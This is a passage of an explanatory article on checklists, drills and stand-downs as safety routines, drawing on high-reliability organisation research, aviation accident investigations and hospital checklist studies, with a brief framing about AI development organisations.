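# Checklists, drills and stand-downs as safety routines in AI development organisations

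## High-reliability organisations and three kinds of safety routine

Checklists, drills and stand-downs are safety routines, which organisations repeat in a planned way to catch errors before they do harm. Airlines, hospitals and navies have relied on them for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) adopted similar measures more recently, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their model training. Much of the theory behind these routines comes from research on high-reliability organisations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations.

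A checklist is a short written list of steps or conditions that people must confirm at a fixed point in the work. It guards against forgotten steps, but only those that somebody thought to write down. A pilot who has set the wing flaps for take-off thousands of times can still forget to do so after an interruption, and reading through a checklist gives the crew a chance to notice before the aircraft leaves the ground.

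In a drill, the people who would respond to a real emergency rehearse their response with the equipment they would use. Organisations hold drills because ordinary work gives no practice in rare events. Staff may have read the emergency procedure and still not know where the equipment is, who gives the order or how long the first step takes.

A stand-down is a deliberate, temporary halt of normal work to inspect, repair or retrain, usually after accidents or warning signs. Managers use it to address faults that build up during work, such as worn equipment, lapsed training and shortcuts that have spread through a team. People who are busy keeping an operation going seldom have time to look for these faults. Some organisations set conditions in advance, called exit criteria, that they must meet before work resumes.

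Shortcuts spread partly through the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a rule because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) describes a similar case, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Debris hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA's top managers classed the new strike as "almost in-family", meaning they thought they already understood such events. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and the crew of seven died.

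### Terms from AI training

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training run adjusts those numbers, often over weeks or months, so that the model does better at its tasks. Part of the training usually takes place in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and is scored on the attempt. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, without changing its numbers. Developers commonly run training and evaluations inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach, such as the internet or the company's other machines.

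AI development can suffer from forgotten steps, unpractised responses and accumulating faults. An engineer may leave a network connection open when a run begins, or a team may learn only during an incident that nobody on shift knows how to stop a job. A mistaken scoring rule is an accumulating fault, because it rewards the wrong behaviour for as long as the run continues. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed that people and AI systems in high-risk work should together function as a high-reliability organisation.

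### The Berkeley studies

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, HRO research began in 1984, when three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started to study organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the US Marine Corps; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

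The Berkeley group studied organisations that could fail disastrously but mostly had not, whereas studies of technological disaster usually start from an accident and work backwards. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the project, Roberts names the three sites as the US Navy's Nimitz-class carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three sites felt that they faced the same challenges. After that, the researchers relied mainly on long observation. Roberts writes that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value early on, because researchers have to know roughly how a place works before they know what to ask.

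The research on aircraft carriers became the best known. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on two ships, Carl Vinson and Enterprise, which they had followed under four captains during training off California and across the Pacific. Carrier crews launch and land jets on a short runway that moves with the sea, among fuel and live weapons, and many of the sailors are about twenty. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. Existing theories of management would have predicted confusion and frequent accidents.

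Cross-checking was part of the explanation. A landing aircraft hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and the crew must adjust four engines below deck for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the tailhook, and setting it for too light a one can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, people in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen more around the ship may be listening. The experienced listeners reacted when something departed from what they expected to hear, without following every word.

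By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on Enterprise, which took about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Experienced deck officers and chiefs estimated that the whole US fleet had six or seven serious setting errors over twenty years. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell from its records how often the cross-checks saved an aircraft and how often there was no error to catch.

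The researchers were also surprised by how little rank counted during flight operations. Any sailor on the deck, however junior, had the authority and the obligation to suspend flying on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Senior people might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. In effect, any sailor who saw a problem could call a very short stand-down.

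The navy relied less on written procedure than an outsider might expect. Rochlin and his co-authors called the manuals "the book of historical errors". The manuals ruled out actions that had gone badly before but contained little about how to run the whole ship well. Sailors learned that at sea, from long-serving chief petty officers and from continual training in which nearly everyone was teaching someone else.

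Weick and Roberts later tried to explain how so many people avoid error together. In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), they used "collective mind" for a pattern of behaviour in which each person acts, keeps in view how that action connects with what others are doing, and fits it to the needs of the whole system. They called doing this with care "heedful interrelating" and argued that errors become more likely as the care declines, even if each person still does an assigned job. For example, a sailor who repeats an engine setting over the telephone is doing the job, but a heedful sailor would also ask why the setting does not match the type of aircraft on approach. In an essay on the Mann Gulch forest fire, Weick recalled from the same research that people who avoid accidents on carriers also check that they have a way out before they get into anything.

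### The five principles

In a 1999 paper, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew the field studies together and shifted attention from the structure of HROs to what people in them do from moment to moment. According to *Organizing for High Reliability*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, they identified five processes that together produce "mindfulness", a detailed awareness of what is going on combined with the ability to act on it. Weick and Sutcliffe turned these processes into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected*. The main example in the 2007 edition is a failure, the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000. A crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres, but it escaped, burned 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

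Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of a wider fault, including near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. It can lead organisations to reward people who report their own mistakes. In an example from the 1999 paper, a sailor on an aircraft carrier received a commendation for reporting that they had lost a tool, even though the report grounded all the aircraft.

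Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first explanation, especially when an event looks familiar. One way to practise it that takes little effort is to test an assumption on a small scale before relying on it. At Cerro Grande, the crew first burned a single acre to see how the grass behaved. Weick and Sutcliffe credit the crew for this, but add that it is hard to notice reasons for stopping when twenty people are standing around ready to start.

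Sensitivity to operations is attention to the actual state of front-line work rather than to the plan for it. For example, the open telephone and radio traffic during carrier landings lets many people hear at once how things stand. At Cerro Grande, by contrast, the burn boss, the person in charge of the fire, asked a dispatcher for a fresh crew to stop the fire from escaping. The dispatcher would release one only if the burn boss declared that the fire had already escaped, and the fire grew while they argued.

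Commitment to resilience means expecting that some errors will get through and preparing to contain them. Drills are part of this preparation. Weick and Sutcliffe write that HROs imagine worst-case conditions and practise their own equivalent of fire drills. HROs also keep people and equipment in reserve. The last firefighters holding the line at Cerro Grande had been working for close to thirty hours when relief arrived.

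Deference to expertise means that the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called this "underspecification of structures". Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick give a hospital example in *Doing No Harm*. At Virginia Mason Medical Center, any employee can use a patient safety alert to immediately halt any process likely to hurt a patient. Deference can also go too far. A famous firefighter took over at Cerro Grande, and Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that others watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would miss nothing.

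### Why a routine can make an organisation less safe

Checklists have no obvious place among the five principles because of how Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld thought about reliability. They considered repeatability, which engineers often equate with reliability, a poor model for an organisation that meets surprises. They argued that in a good HRO, attention stays steady while action varies with the situation. An organisation whose actions never vary can deal only with the situations that its procedure writers foresaw. Success adds to the problem, because people who have followed a procedure many times without trouble tend to stop thinking about its purpose. *Managing the Unexpected* includes the "drift into automatic processing" among the dangers of success. Twenty years earlier, Rochlin and colleagues had named stability, routinisation and lack of challenge as threats to high reliability.

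The paperwork for the Cerro Grande burn shows how a completed form can mislead. Before lighting a planned fire, the burn boss had to score each factor in its difficulty and add up the scores. The National Park Service scale was 1, 3 or 5, but he used 1, 2 or 3 because someone had posted the wrong scale online and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. He applied the posted scale correctly, and his total put the burn at low to moderate complexity, which was within his qualifications. The right scale would have put it at moderate to high, and a burn of high complexity needs a differently qualified leader and more people on standby. He had also completed the scores weeks earlier, and policy did not require anyone to repeat them on the day. A crew with no form might have been more cautious than one with a form that wrongly reassured them.

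Drills can outlive their purpose too. Roberts repeats an army story, which she calls apocryphal, about an officer inspecting a gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody could explain why. A veteran of the previous war recognised that the man was holding the horses. Roberts thinks HROs probably keep some obsolete steps like this, but her group knew too little about the organisations' histories to have spotted them.

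None of the HRO researchers concluded that organisations should do without written procedures. On the carriers the standard procedures were unusually robust, and crews changed them only after some unit had demonstrated an improvement in the field. Crews kept re-examining even settled procedures, because new officers arrived with questions and old chiefs defended the existing way. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety network, likewise treats standardisation in hospitals as necessary but not sufficient for reliable care. If this view is right, a checklist should lose much of its value once people tick it without looking, and studies of checklists in cockpits and hospitals can test this.

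### How good the evidence is

The Berkeley researchers watched a few organisations closely for a long time. This method can show what people in such places do, but it is a weak way to find out which of their habits prevent accidents. Roberts concedes that most HRO research "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers first pick organisations they believe to be reliable and then describe them. If junior sailors could halt flying on every carrier, including those with bad accident records, the practice would not explain why some ships do better, but a researcher who had visited only the good ships would not discover this. The group also studied only parts of organisations, such as flight operations on a ship that also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed six thousand people.

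One of the ships, Enterprise, had a serious accident at about the time of the study, when it ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and his co-authors suggest in a note that a difficult exercise that combined what were usually two may have contributed. A 2003 article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) describes the crew of another vessel, the submarine USS Greeneville, as going from high to low reliability in a matter of hours. In 2001 the submarine surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship, killing nine people, after two crew members whose jobs required them to question their commanding officer's actions had not done so.

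The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Over the same decades the Navy also changed its aircraft, angled its flight decks and brought in better landing aids, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the way crews organise themselves.

Later researchers tried to measure the five principles and relate them to harm. *The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) introduced the best-known instrument, a set of nine statements about how nurses on a hospital unit work together, with one or two for each principle. One statement for preoccupation with failure is "We spend time identifying activities we do not want to go wrong". Nurses rate each statement, and the unit's score is the average of their ratings. Vogus and Sutcliffe sent the questionnaire to 3,298 registered nurses and got 1,685 back, from 125 units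 in 13 hospitals, all in one Catholic health system. They then counted the medication errors and patient falls that 94 of the units reported over the following six months.

Their statistical model has the form

ln(expected number of reported errors) = a + b × (unit's score) + other factors,

where the other factors include nurses' education and experience, the number of patients per nurse and the type of unit. The estimate of b was −0.678, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.907 to −0.448. Since e^−0.678 is about 0.51, a unit that scored one point higher would be expected to report roughly half as many medication errors. For falls the coefficient was −0.629, a reduction of about 47 per cent.

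Those effects are probably smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, a whole point is a big difference on this scale. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), Vogus and Sutcliffe's follow-up covering 78 units, reports a standard deviation between units of only 0.35 points. Second, the original model predicted the number of errors without adjusting for unit size, although big units have more patients to make errors with. The follow-up included the number of beds, which strongly predicted reported errors, and larger units had lower safety scores. In units with average trust in the manager, the coefficient for the score was now −0.34, or about 29 per cent fewer reported errors per point. Two units one standard deviation apart would differ by about 11 per cent, a little over one error in six months for the average unit. Unit size may not account for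 the whole drop in the coefficient, because the two samples differ in other ways too.

Reported errors are also an imperfect measure of actual errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier work in which hospital reporting systems picked up only 5 to 15 per cent of medication errors. A unit that talks openly about mistakes might well report more of them. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors, and the 1999 HRO paper relied on her result. Vogus and Sutcliffe answer that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to the units with more reported errors, which suggests that the reports track real harm to some extent. The ratings are not a fully independent check, because a manager who has read many incident reports is likely to rate the unit lower for that reason. Vogus and Sutcliffe conclude that the work should be repeated with direct observation of errors.

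The follow-up looked at care pathways, which are standard written plans for treating a particular condition. High safety scores were associated with a larger reduction in reported errors on units that used pathways extensively than on units that used them less, a difference of about three errors per unit. A similar but smaller effect, about one error, appeared where nurses trusted their manager. So standard procedure and attentive staff seem to work better together than apart, which is roughly what the carrier researchers believed. However, the hospitals did not assign pathways at random, and units that adopt them may differ in other ways.

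Hospitals have since adopted HRO principles as whole programmes, with mixed results. PSNet's primer, last reviewed in 2024, notes that few studies report the principles' impact on patient safety. It describes a Canadian health system where falls, pressure injuries and infections declined in the year after it introduced a five-point strategy, and a US hospital that reported fewer infections after changes to leadership, culture and process. Both changed several things at once. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children's hospitals and found no clear association between a hospital's overall high-reliability score and an index of serious harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). Higher scores for safety culture were associated with less harm (odds ratio 0.63, interval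 0.42 to 0.95), but higher scores for leadership were not. With only 25 hospitals and several comparisons, the single positive finding could easily be chance. The question was still open in 2026, when Morales, Hilton and colleagues undertook a scoping review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*. Scoping reviews map the existing studies and do not usually pool them into one estimate of effect.

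Very little of this research tests a single routine. The nine statements of the Safety Organizing Scale cover whether nurses discuss risks, skills and mistakes. None covers the use of checklists, drills or work stoppages, and the closest to a routine is a statement about what nurses discuss at handover. The carrier studies describe dozens of practices that operate together. HRO research therefore does not show whether a monthly drill is worth an afternoon.

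### The dispute with normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the search for reliable organisations was too hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that certain technologies combine two dangerous properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A system with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however careful the staff are, which is why Perrow called such accidents normal. He wrote of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line quoted in *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society.

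Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld replied that a system's complexity and coupling depend partly on the people who run it. People who pay close attention understand more of a complex system, and people who are willing to interrupt a process loosen its coupling. A stand-down loosens coupling directly by adding slack to work that had none. The reply is convincing for operations that somebody can stop, but less so once an aircraft is seconds from landing on the deck, so a lot depends on how early people notice trouble.

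In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He fairly described the HRO position as the view that well-designed organisations can compensate for human frailty and so be more rational than the individuals in them. But he found a long series of close calls in a weapons system with an excellent public record, and he judged that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He argued that organisations have reasons to play down their close calls, so a lack of accidents is poor evidence of safety. The Navy's undocumented engine settings show how this could affect even careful fieldwork. La Porte objected that his group had never promised freedom from accidents. Weick and Sutcliffe likewise claim only that HROs have "fewer than their fair share" of accidents, and they distinguish HROs by their ability to keep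 working despite errors. This makes the HRO position easier to defend but harder to test, because nobody has worked out what a fair share would be.

Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, is more confident than Perrow that better engineering and organisation can prevent accidents, but she and her colleagues faulted the HRO researchers for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. A crew can follow a procedure dependably and cause an accident because the procedure is wrong, as happened with the scoring of the Cerro Grande burn. A machine that often breaks down can still be safe if it always fails harmlessly. Leveson's group also doubted that all the organisations in the Berkeley studies were as tightly coupled as the theory supposed. Rochlin and his colleagues had already remarked that air traffic controllers keep a wide safety margin through fixed rules, such as a five-mile interval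 between aircraft. That spacing gives controllers time to correct mistakes, and it may explain some of the safety that HRO researchers attributed to culture.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained in 2007 that HRO researchers could not agree on what an HRO is. Roberts answers with six criteria that Rochlin published in 1993. Among them, the organisation must maintain both safety and service, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it is reluctant to learn by trial and error because the first error may leave no chance for another trial. Most of the criteria describe the demands on an organisation rather than how well it meets them, so a badly run nuclear plant would satisfy nearly all of them. Roberts admits that the contributors to her volume still disagree about the definition, and she regrets that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

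The Understanding Society essay also criticises Weick and Sutcliffe for paying little attention to top managers who put safety first when it competes with cost and profit, and to a safety executive with real authority who is independent of production. Other writers consider both essential. In the carrier study, the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one crew's training before deployment. A deckhand could stop flight operations for a few minutes, but nobody on the deck had the authority to restore the lost training time. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, where the researchers saw visibly greater risks to people and equipment. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship is not ready until the situation is far into the red zone.

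## Checklists in aircraft cockpits

The US Army Air Corps adopted written checklists after the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off from Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. The aircraft had internal locks to stop the wind from moving its control surfaces while it was parked, and the pilots had to release them from the cockpit. On earlier aircraft, according to the Model 299's co-pilot, Donald Putt, the lock was a piece of wood with a red streamer attached. In an account that appears in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, Putt recalled that neither he nor the pilot, Major Ployer Hill, had released the locks.

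A board of officers worked out why the crew did not notice the problem in time. According to its findings, reprinted in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the lock had held the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, slightly raised. This made little difference on the ground, but in the air the force on the elevators grew with the square of the speed and pushed the nose up until the wings stalled. Pushing the controls forward moved small tabs on the elevators that lifted the nose further. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would discover the problem early enough to avoid a crash. Hill, who was flying the type for the first time, and Boeing's chief test pilot, who was behind him in the cockpit, both died of their injuries.

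According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the Air Corps decided that the limiting factor was human memory rather than the size or complexity of the aircraft. Its staff wrote checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. A British squadron had written something similar for the Bristol Fighter in 1918, but in 1937 the Royal Air Force still expected pilots to memorise their checks. The magazine credits the checklist with saving thousands of lives. This may well be true, but the article offers no comparison to support the number, and aircraft and training also improved over the same decades.

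### How cockpit checklists work

US rules require airlines to give crews an approved checklist for each type of aircraft, so that pilots do not have to rely on memory. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) described how airlines used these checklists and how pilots misused them.

A flight has several short checklists, each for one stage, such as starting the engines, taxiing to the runway or taking off. The captain or the pilot flying has to judge when to call for each list. Many pilots use an event as a cue. For example, they call for the list before engine start when the passenger doors close, and the list before take-off when the aircraft reaches the line just short of the runway. These cues were usually personal habits rather than part of the airline's procedures, and a busy pilot could miss one.

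Pilots go through a checklist in two main ways. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out a step and the other carries it out and reports the new setting. With "challenge and response", the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to confirm the important settings. One pilot reads an item, both look at the control or gauge, and the other pilot states what it shows. Most airlines preferred challenge and response or a mixture of the two methods. Challenge and response gives the crew two chances to get each setting right, whereas a pilot who loses their place in a do-list may miss a step that no later check will catch.

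Crews have separate checklists for emergencies and equipment faults, usually in a manual or handbook. Pilots seldom need these on a passenger flight, and they know that a mistake could turn a fault into an accident. A short-haul pilot may go through the normal checklists three to ten times a day and almost always find everything in order. Degani and Wiener concentrated on the normal checklists.

### What Degani and Wiener found

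The researchers watched 42 crews at one US airline from the cockpit jump seat, over 72 flights and about 140 hours. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports.

Some pilots recited the checklist from memory. On several night flights, a pilot took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it, and others touched the card without taking it out of its slot. Some pilots read out items without looking up to check their partner's answers, while others answered as soon as they heard the item, before they could have looked at it. Crews also called out several items together and answered them in a batch. Of six crews watched on the Boeing 757, two skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg. In both cases, the leg was a short last flight of the day that followed a long one, and the first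 officer did not object. Degani and Wiener did not count most of the other lapses, so their study can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

Pilots can miss an error even when they look at the control. Many of those interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because they always found it there. Something similar may have happened on Delta Flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 after the crew failed to extend the wing flaps. The cockpit recording included the correct reply to the flaps item, but it came less than a second after the challenge. This supports the high-reliability researchers' view that a routine loses much of its value when people perform it without attention.

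Degani and Wiener proposed 16 guidelines for designing and using checklists. They recommended dividing long lists into smaller groups, each matching a cockpit system or function. One airline's lists for a short-haul jet had 81 items between engine start and take-off, and its pilots worried about poor checklist discipline. Lists grow partly because adding an item is an easy way to show that somebody has dealt with a problem. On the 757, for example, the no-smoking sign used to come on automatically. After two 757s landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle, a government inspector made pilots switch the sign on by hand as a signal to the cabin, and added this step to the landing checklist. Short lists have a weakness too. Degani and Wiener suspected that the 757 crews were tempted to memorise theirs because it had so few items.

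Degani and Wiener recommended that checklist items follow the layout of the cockpit, so that the eyes and hands move in a regular path, and fit the work going on around the aircraft. A fuel check is badly placed if the fuel truck usually arrives later. The most critical items should come as close as possible to the start, even if this breaks the other ordering rules, because the chance of an interruption grows as the list goes on. Degani and Wiener also wanted crews to check a very few critical settings, such as the flaps, on two separate lists. A pilot's reply to an item should state the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", because pilots can say "checked" without looking.

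Interruptions are a particular problem with a paper card, which does not show where the crew stopped. Several airlines told pilots to call out "hold" and name the item, but most pilots interviewed said they very rarely did. Pilots at one airline pulled out a retractable compass to remind themselves that they were waiting for fuel. Another airline made crews restart the list from the top, which Degani and Wiener thought reasonable only if the list was fairly short. They recommended making a spoken "checklist complete" the final item and leaving enough time in the schedule for a crew to catch up after a delay.

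Letting crews mark off completed steps should also help. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that operators miss about one item in 100 on a list without check-off marks and three in 1,000 on a list with them. They also describe a 1982 simulator experiment in which crews made fewer errors with a computerised checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft, although they finished faster with paper. Degani and Wiener based most of their 16 guidelines on observation, incident reports and general psychology rather than on tests like this, and warned that some of the guidelines could conflict.

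### Northwest Flight 255

On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels, on the back and front edges of the wing, to get enough lift at low speed. The aircraft flew for 14 seconds before hitting a light pole. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. With the flaps and slats set correctly, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988).

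Northwest's procedure required the first officer to extend the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. The captain would then call for the taxi checklist, and both pilots would confirm the flap setting as its first item. If the captain forgot, the first officer was supposed to ask. On this flight the captain never called for the list and the first officer never asked, so the crew did not start it and putting the flap check first could not help.

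Several things distracted the crew of Northwest Flight 255. Air traffic control had assigned a different runway from the one in their paperwork, so the first officer had to listen to a new airport bulletin and look up whether the aircraft was light enough for that runway. The captain then missed a turning. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of moving off. By the time Flight 255's crew had dealt with the interruptions, they were well past the place where they would normally have done the checklist. The NTSB believed the crew thought they had already completed it.

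The airline moved the flaps check from the before-take-off list to the taxi list in 1985, but kept it on both lists during the changeover, until December 1986, eight months before the crash. The crew of Flight 255 went through the before-take-off list informally and properly completed three of its four remaining items, so a second flaps check might have prevented the crash.

The aircraft also had an automatic warning that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps in the wrong position, but its power supply had no electricity. The NTSB traced the probable fault to a circuit breaker but could not tell whether somebody had opened it, it had tripped, or it had failed to conduct. A cockpit light indicated faults in the warning unit, but the manufacturer had designed it to help mechanics decide when to replace the unit, and it did not come on when the incoming power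 failed.

Some Northwest crews would briefly advance the throttles while taxiing to see whether the warning sounded. If it stayed silent, they assumed the aircraft was ready, but a failed warning system would also have been silent. Wiener, who testified at the hearing, described a "primary backup inversion", in which people start to rely on a device that was meant only to back up their own vigilance. The NTSB found no sign that the crew of Flight 255 had relied on the warning in this way.

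Colleagues described both pilots as meticulous, yet neither seemed uncomfortable running the checklists informally. The NTSB took this as a sign that other crews they had flown with did the same, but could not establish how common the practice was.

### The Bedford crash

The NTSB had better evidence of a crew's habits after a Gulfstream G-IV business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014, killing all seven people on board. The cause resembled that of the Model 299 crash 79 years earlier. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. AIN's *NTSB Faults Pilot Compliance, Gust Lock in GIV Crash* (2015) reported that they did not speak any checklist aloud before the flight. They also skipped the flight-control check, which would have revealed the lock. In this check, a pilot moves each control as far as it will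 go in both directions.

*Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (NTSB, 2015) reports that, according to the aircraft's data recorder, the same crew had failed to do a complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs. Omitting the complete check had become routine, an example of normalisation of deviance. The figure includes partial checks as well as missing ones, so the pilots may have moved some of the controls before some of those take-offs.

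The G-IV had a mechanical interlock meant to prevent take-off with the gust lock on by limiting the movement of the throttle levers to 6 degrees. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved three to four times as far, which explained how the aircraft could reach take-off speed. Gulfstream had relied on a review of engineering drawings, without a working test, to show that the design met the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not caught the fault. When the captain found he could not move the controls, he said the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had aborted within about 11 seconds, but they waited about 10 seconds to brake and another four to reduce power.

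The NTSB could find no data on how often other business-jet crews skipped the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the industry's trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews failed to do the full check on 17.66 per cent of flights. They did only part of it on 22,458 flights (15.62 per cent) and no valid check on 2,923 (2.03 per cent).

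The smaller figure better reflects the danger at Bedford, because even a partial check, as NBAA defined it, included moving at least one control surface through its full range, which that gust lock would have prevented. About one flight in 49 left without even a partial check. The Bedford crew's record was far worse than average, but other crews skipped checks too. The true rates may have been higher, because only about 1 per cent of business-jet operators had a programme to monitor flight data, and those operators were probably more careful than the rest.

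News of the crash had a limited effect. The average share of flights with no check fell from 2.80 per cent before the accident to 1.47 per cent after it, but the earlier average includes January 2013, an unusually bad month with a rate of 6.29 per cent. By the end of 2015 the rate had risen back to 2.03 per cent. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. The overall failure rate was 17.58 per cent in the three months after the NTSB published its final report, almost the same as before.

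### Recording checks and building in safeguards

The Bedford data show how a checklist can fall out of use without managers noticing. Skipping a check almost never has consequences, so a manager can't tell from an uneventful flight whether the crew did it. NBAA recommended that operators start monitoring their flight data, which would let them find such habits before an accident. But a recorder can capture only actions that leave a trace, so it can show that a pilot moved the rudder but not that a pilot looked at a gauge. On Delta Flight 1141, a record of the spoken replies alone would have wrongly indicated that the crew had checked the flaps.

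A safeguard built into the machine can sometimes replace a checklist item that people often skip. The NTSB concluded that a G-IV interlock with the intended 6-degree limit would have kept the aircraft from gaining any significant speed and would most likely have prevented the crash. Even the Model 299 had a crude safeguard of this kind. In one of its locked positions, the control column leaned so far back that a pilot could not get into the seat without releasing the lock, but the lock was in a different position on the day of the crash.

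Airlines disagreed about how far to rely on automatic cockpit warnings. Boeing left items off the 757's normal checklist if the aircraft's computer would alert the crew to them, and the main US airline trade association recommended the same approach. As a result, one airline's list for the period before take-off had 13 items while another's had 50. Supporters argued that a computer monitors more reliably than a person and that shorter lists reduce workload. According to Degani and Wiener, opponents pointed out that the take-off warnings had failed on both Northwest 255 and Delta 1141.

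A warning or interlock works whether or not the crew remember a checklist item, but it can fail without anyone noticing, so somebody has to test it. After the Detroit crash, some airlines told crews to test the take-off warning before every flight. That put an item back on the checklist, and the test could not reveal a fault that developed afterwards. The NTSB therefore also wanted the DC-9-82's fault light changed so that it would come on whenever the warning unit lost power.

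## Checklists in hospitals

Serious complications of medical treatment are far more common than airliner crashes, so researchers can count them before and after staff adopt a checklist. They have done this in intensive care, surgery and childbirth, sometimes in randomised trials. Some studies found large reductions in harm, while others found no reduction.

### The WHO surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the 19-item checklist that the team based on these guidelines. Staff go through it aloud at three pauses.

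The "sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation and its site, and has consented. They also confirm that the site is marked, if necessary, and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Everyone must know about any allergy. The staff confirm that they have assessed the patient's airway, and that intravenous lines and fluids are ready if the patient may lose half a litre of blood or more.

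The "time out" comes just before the first cut and involves everybody in the room. They confirm that everyone has introduced themselves by name and role, and check the patient, site and operation again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthesia staff raise any concerns about the patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team then confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if they need them, and that the right scans are on display.

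The "sign out" comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse reads out the name of the procedure and asks about faulty equipment. The nurse also confirms that staff have accounted for every needle, sponge and instrument and labelled any specimen correctly. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

Many of these items work like challenge and response in a cockpit, where the crew do a task and then use the list to confirm it. The introductions and the surgeon's forecast are meant to make people talk to each other, but a team can tick these items without talking much. Hospitals also have crisis checklists for emergencies during an operation, and researchers have tested these checklists in simulators.

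### Results from eight hospitals and from Ontario

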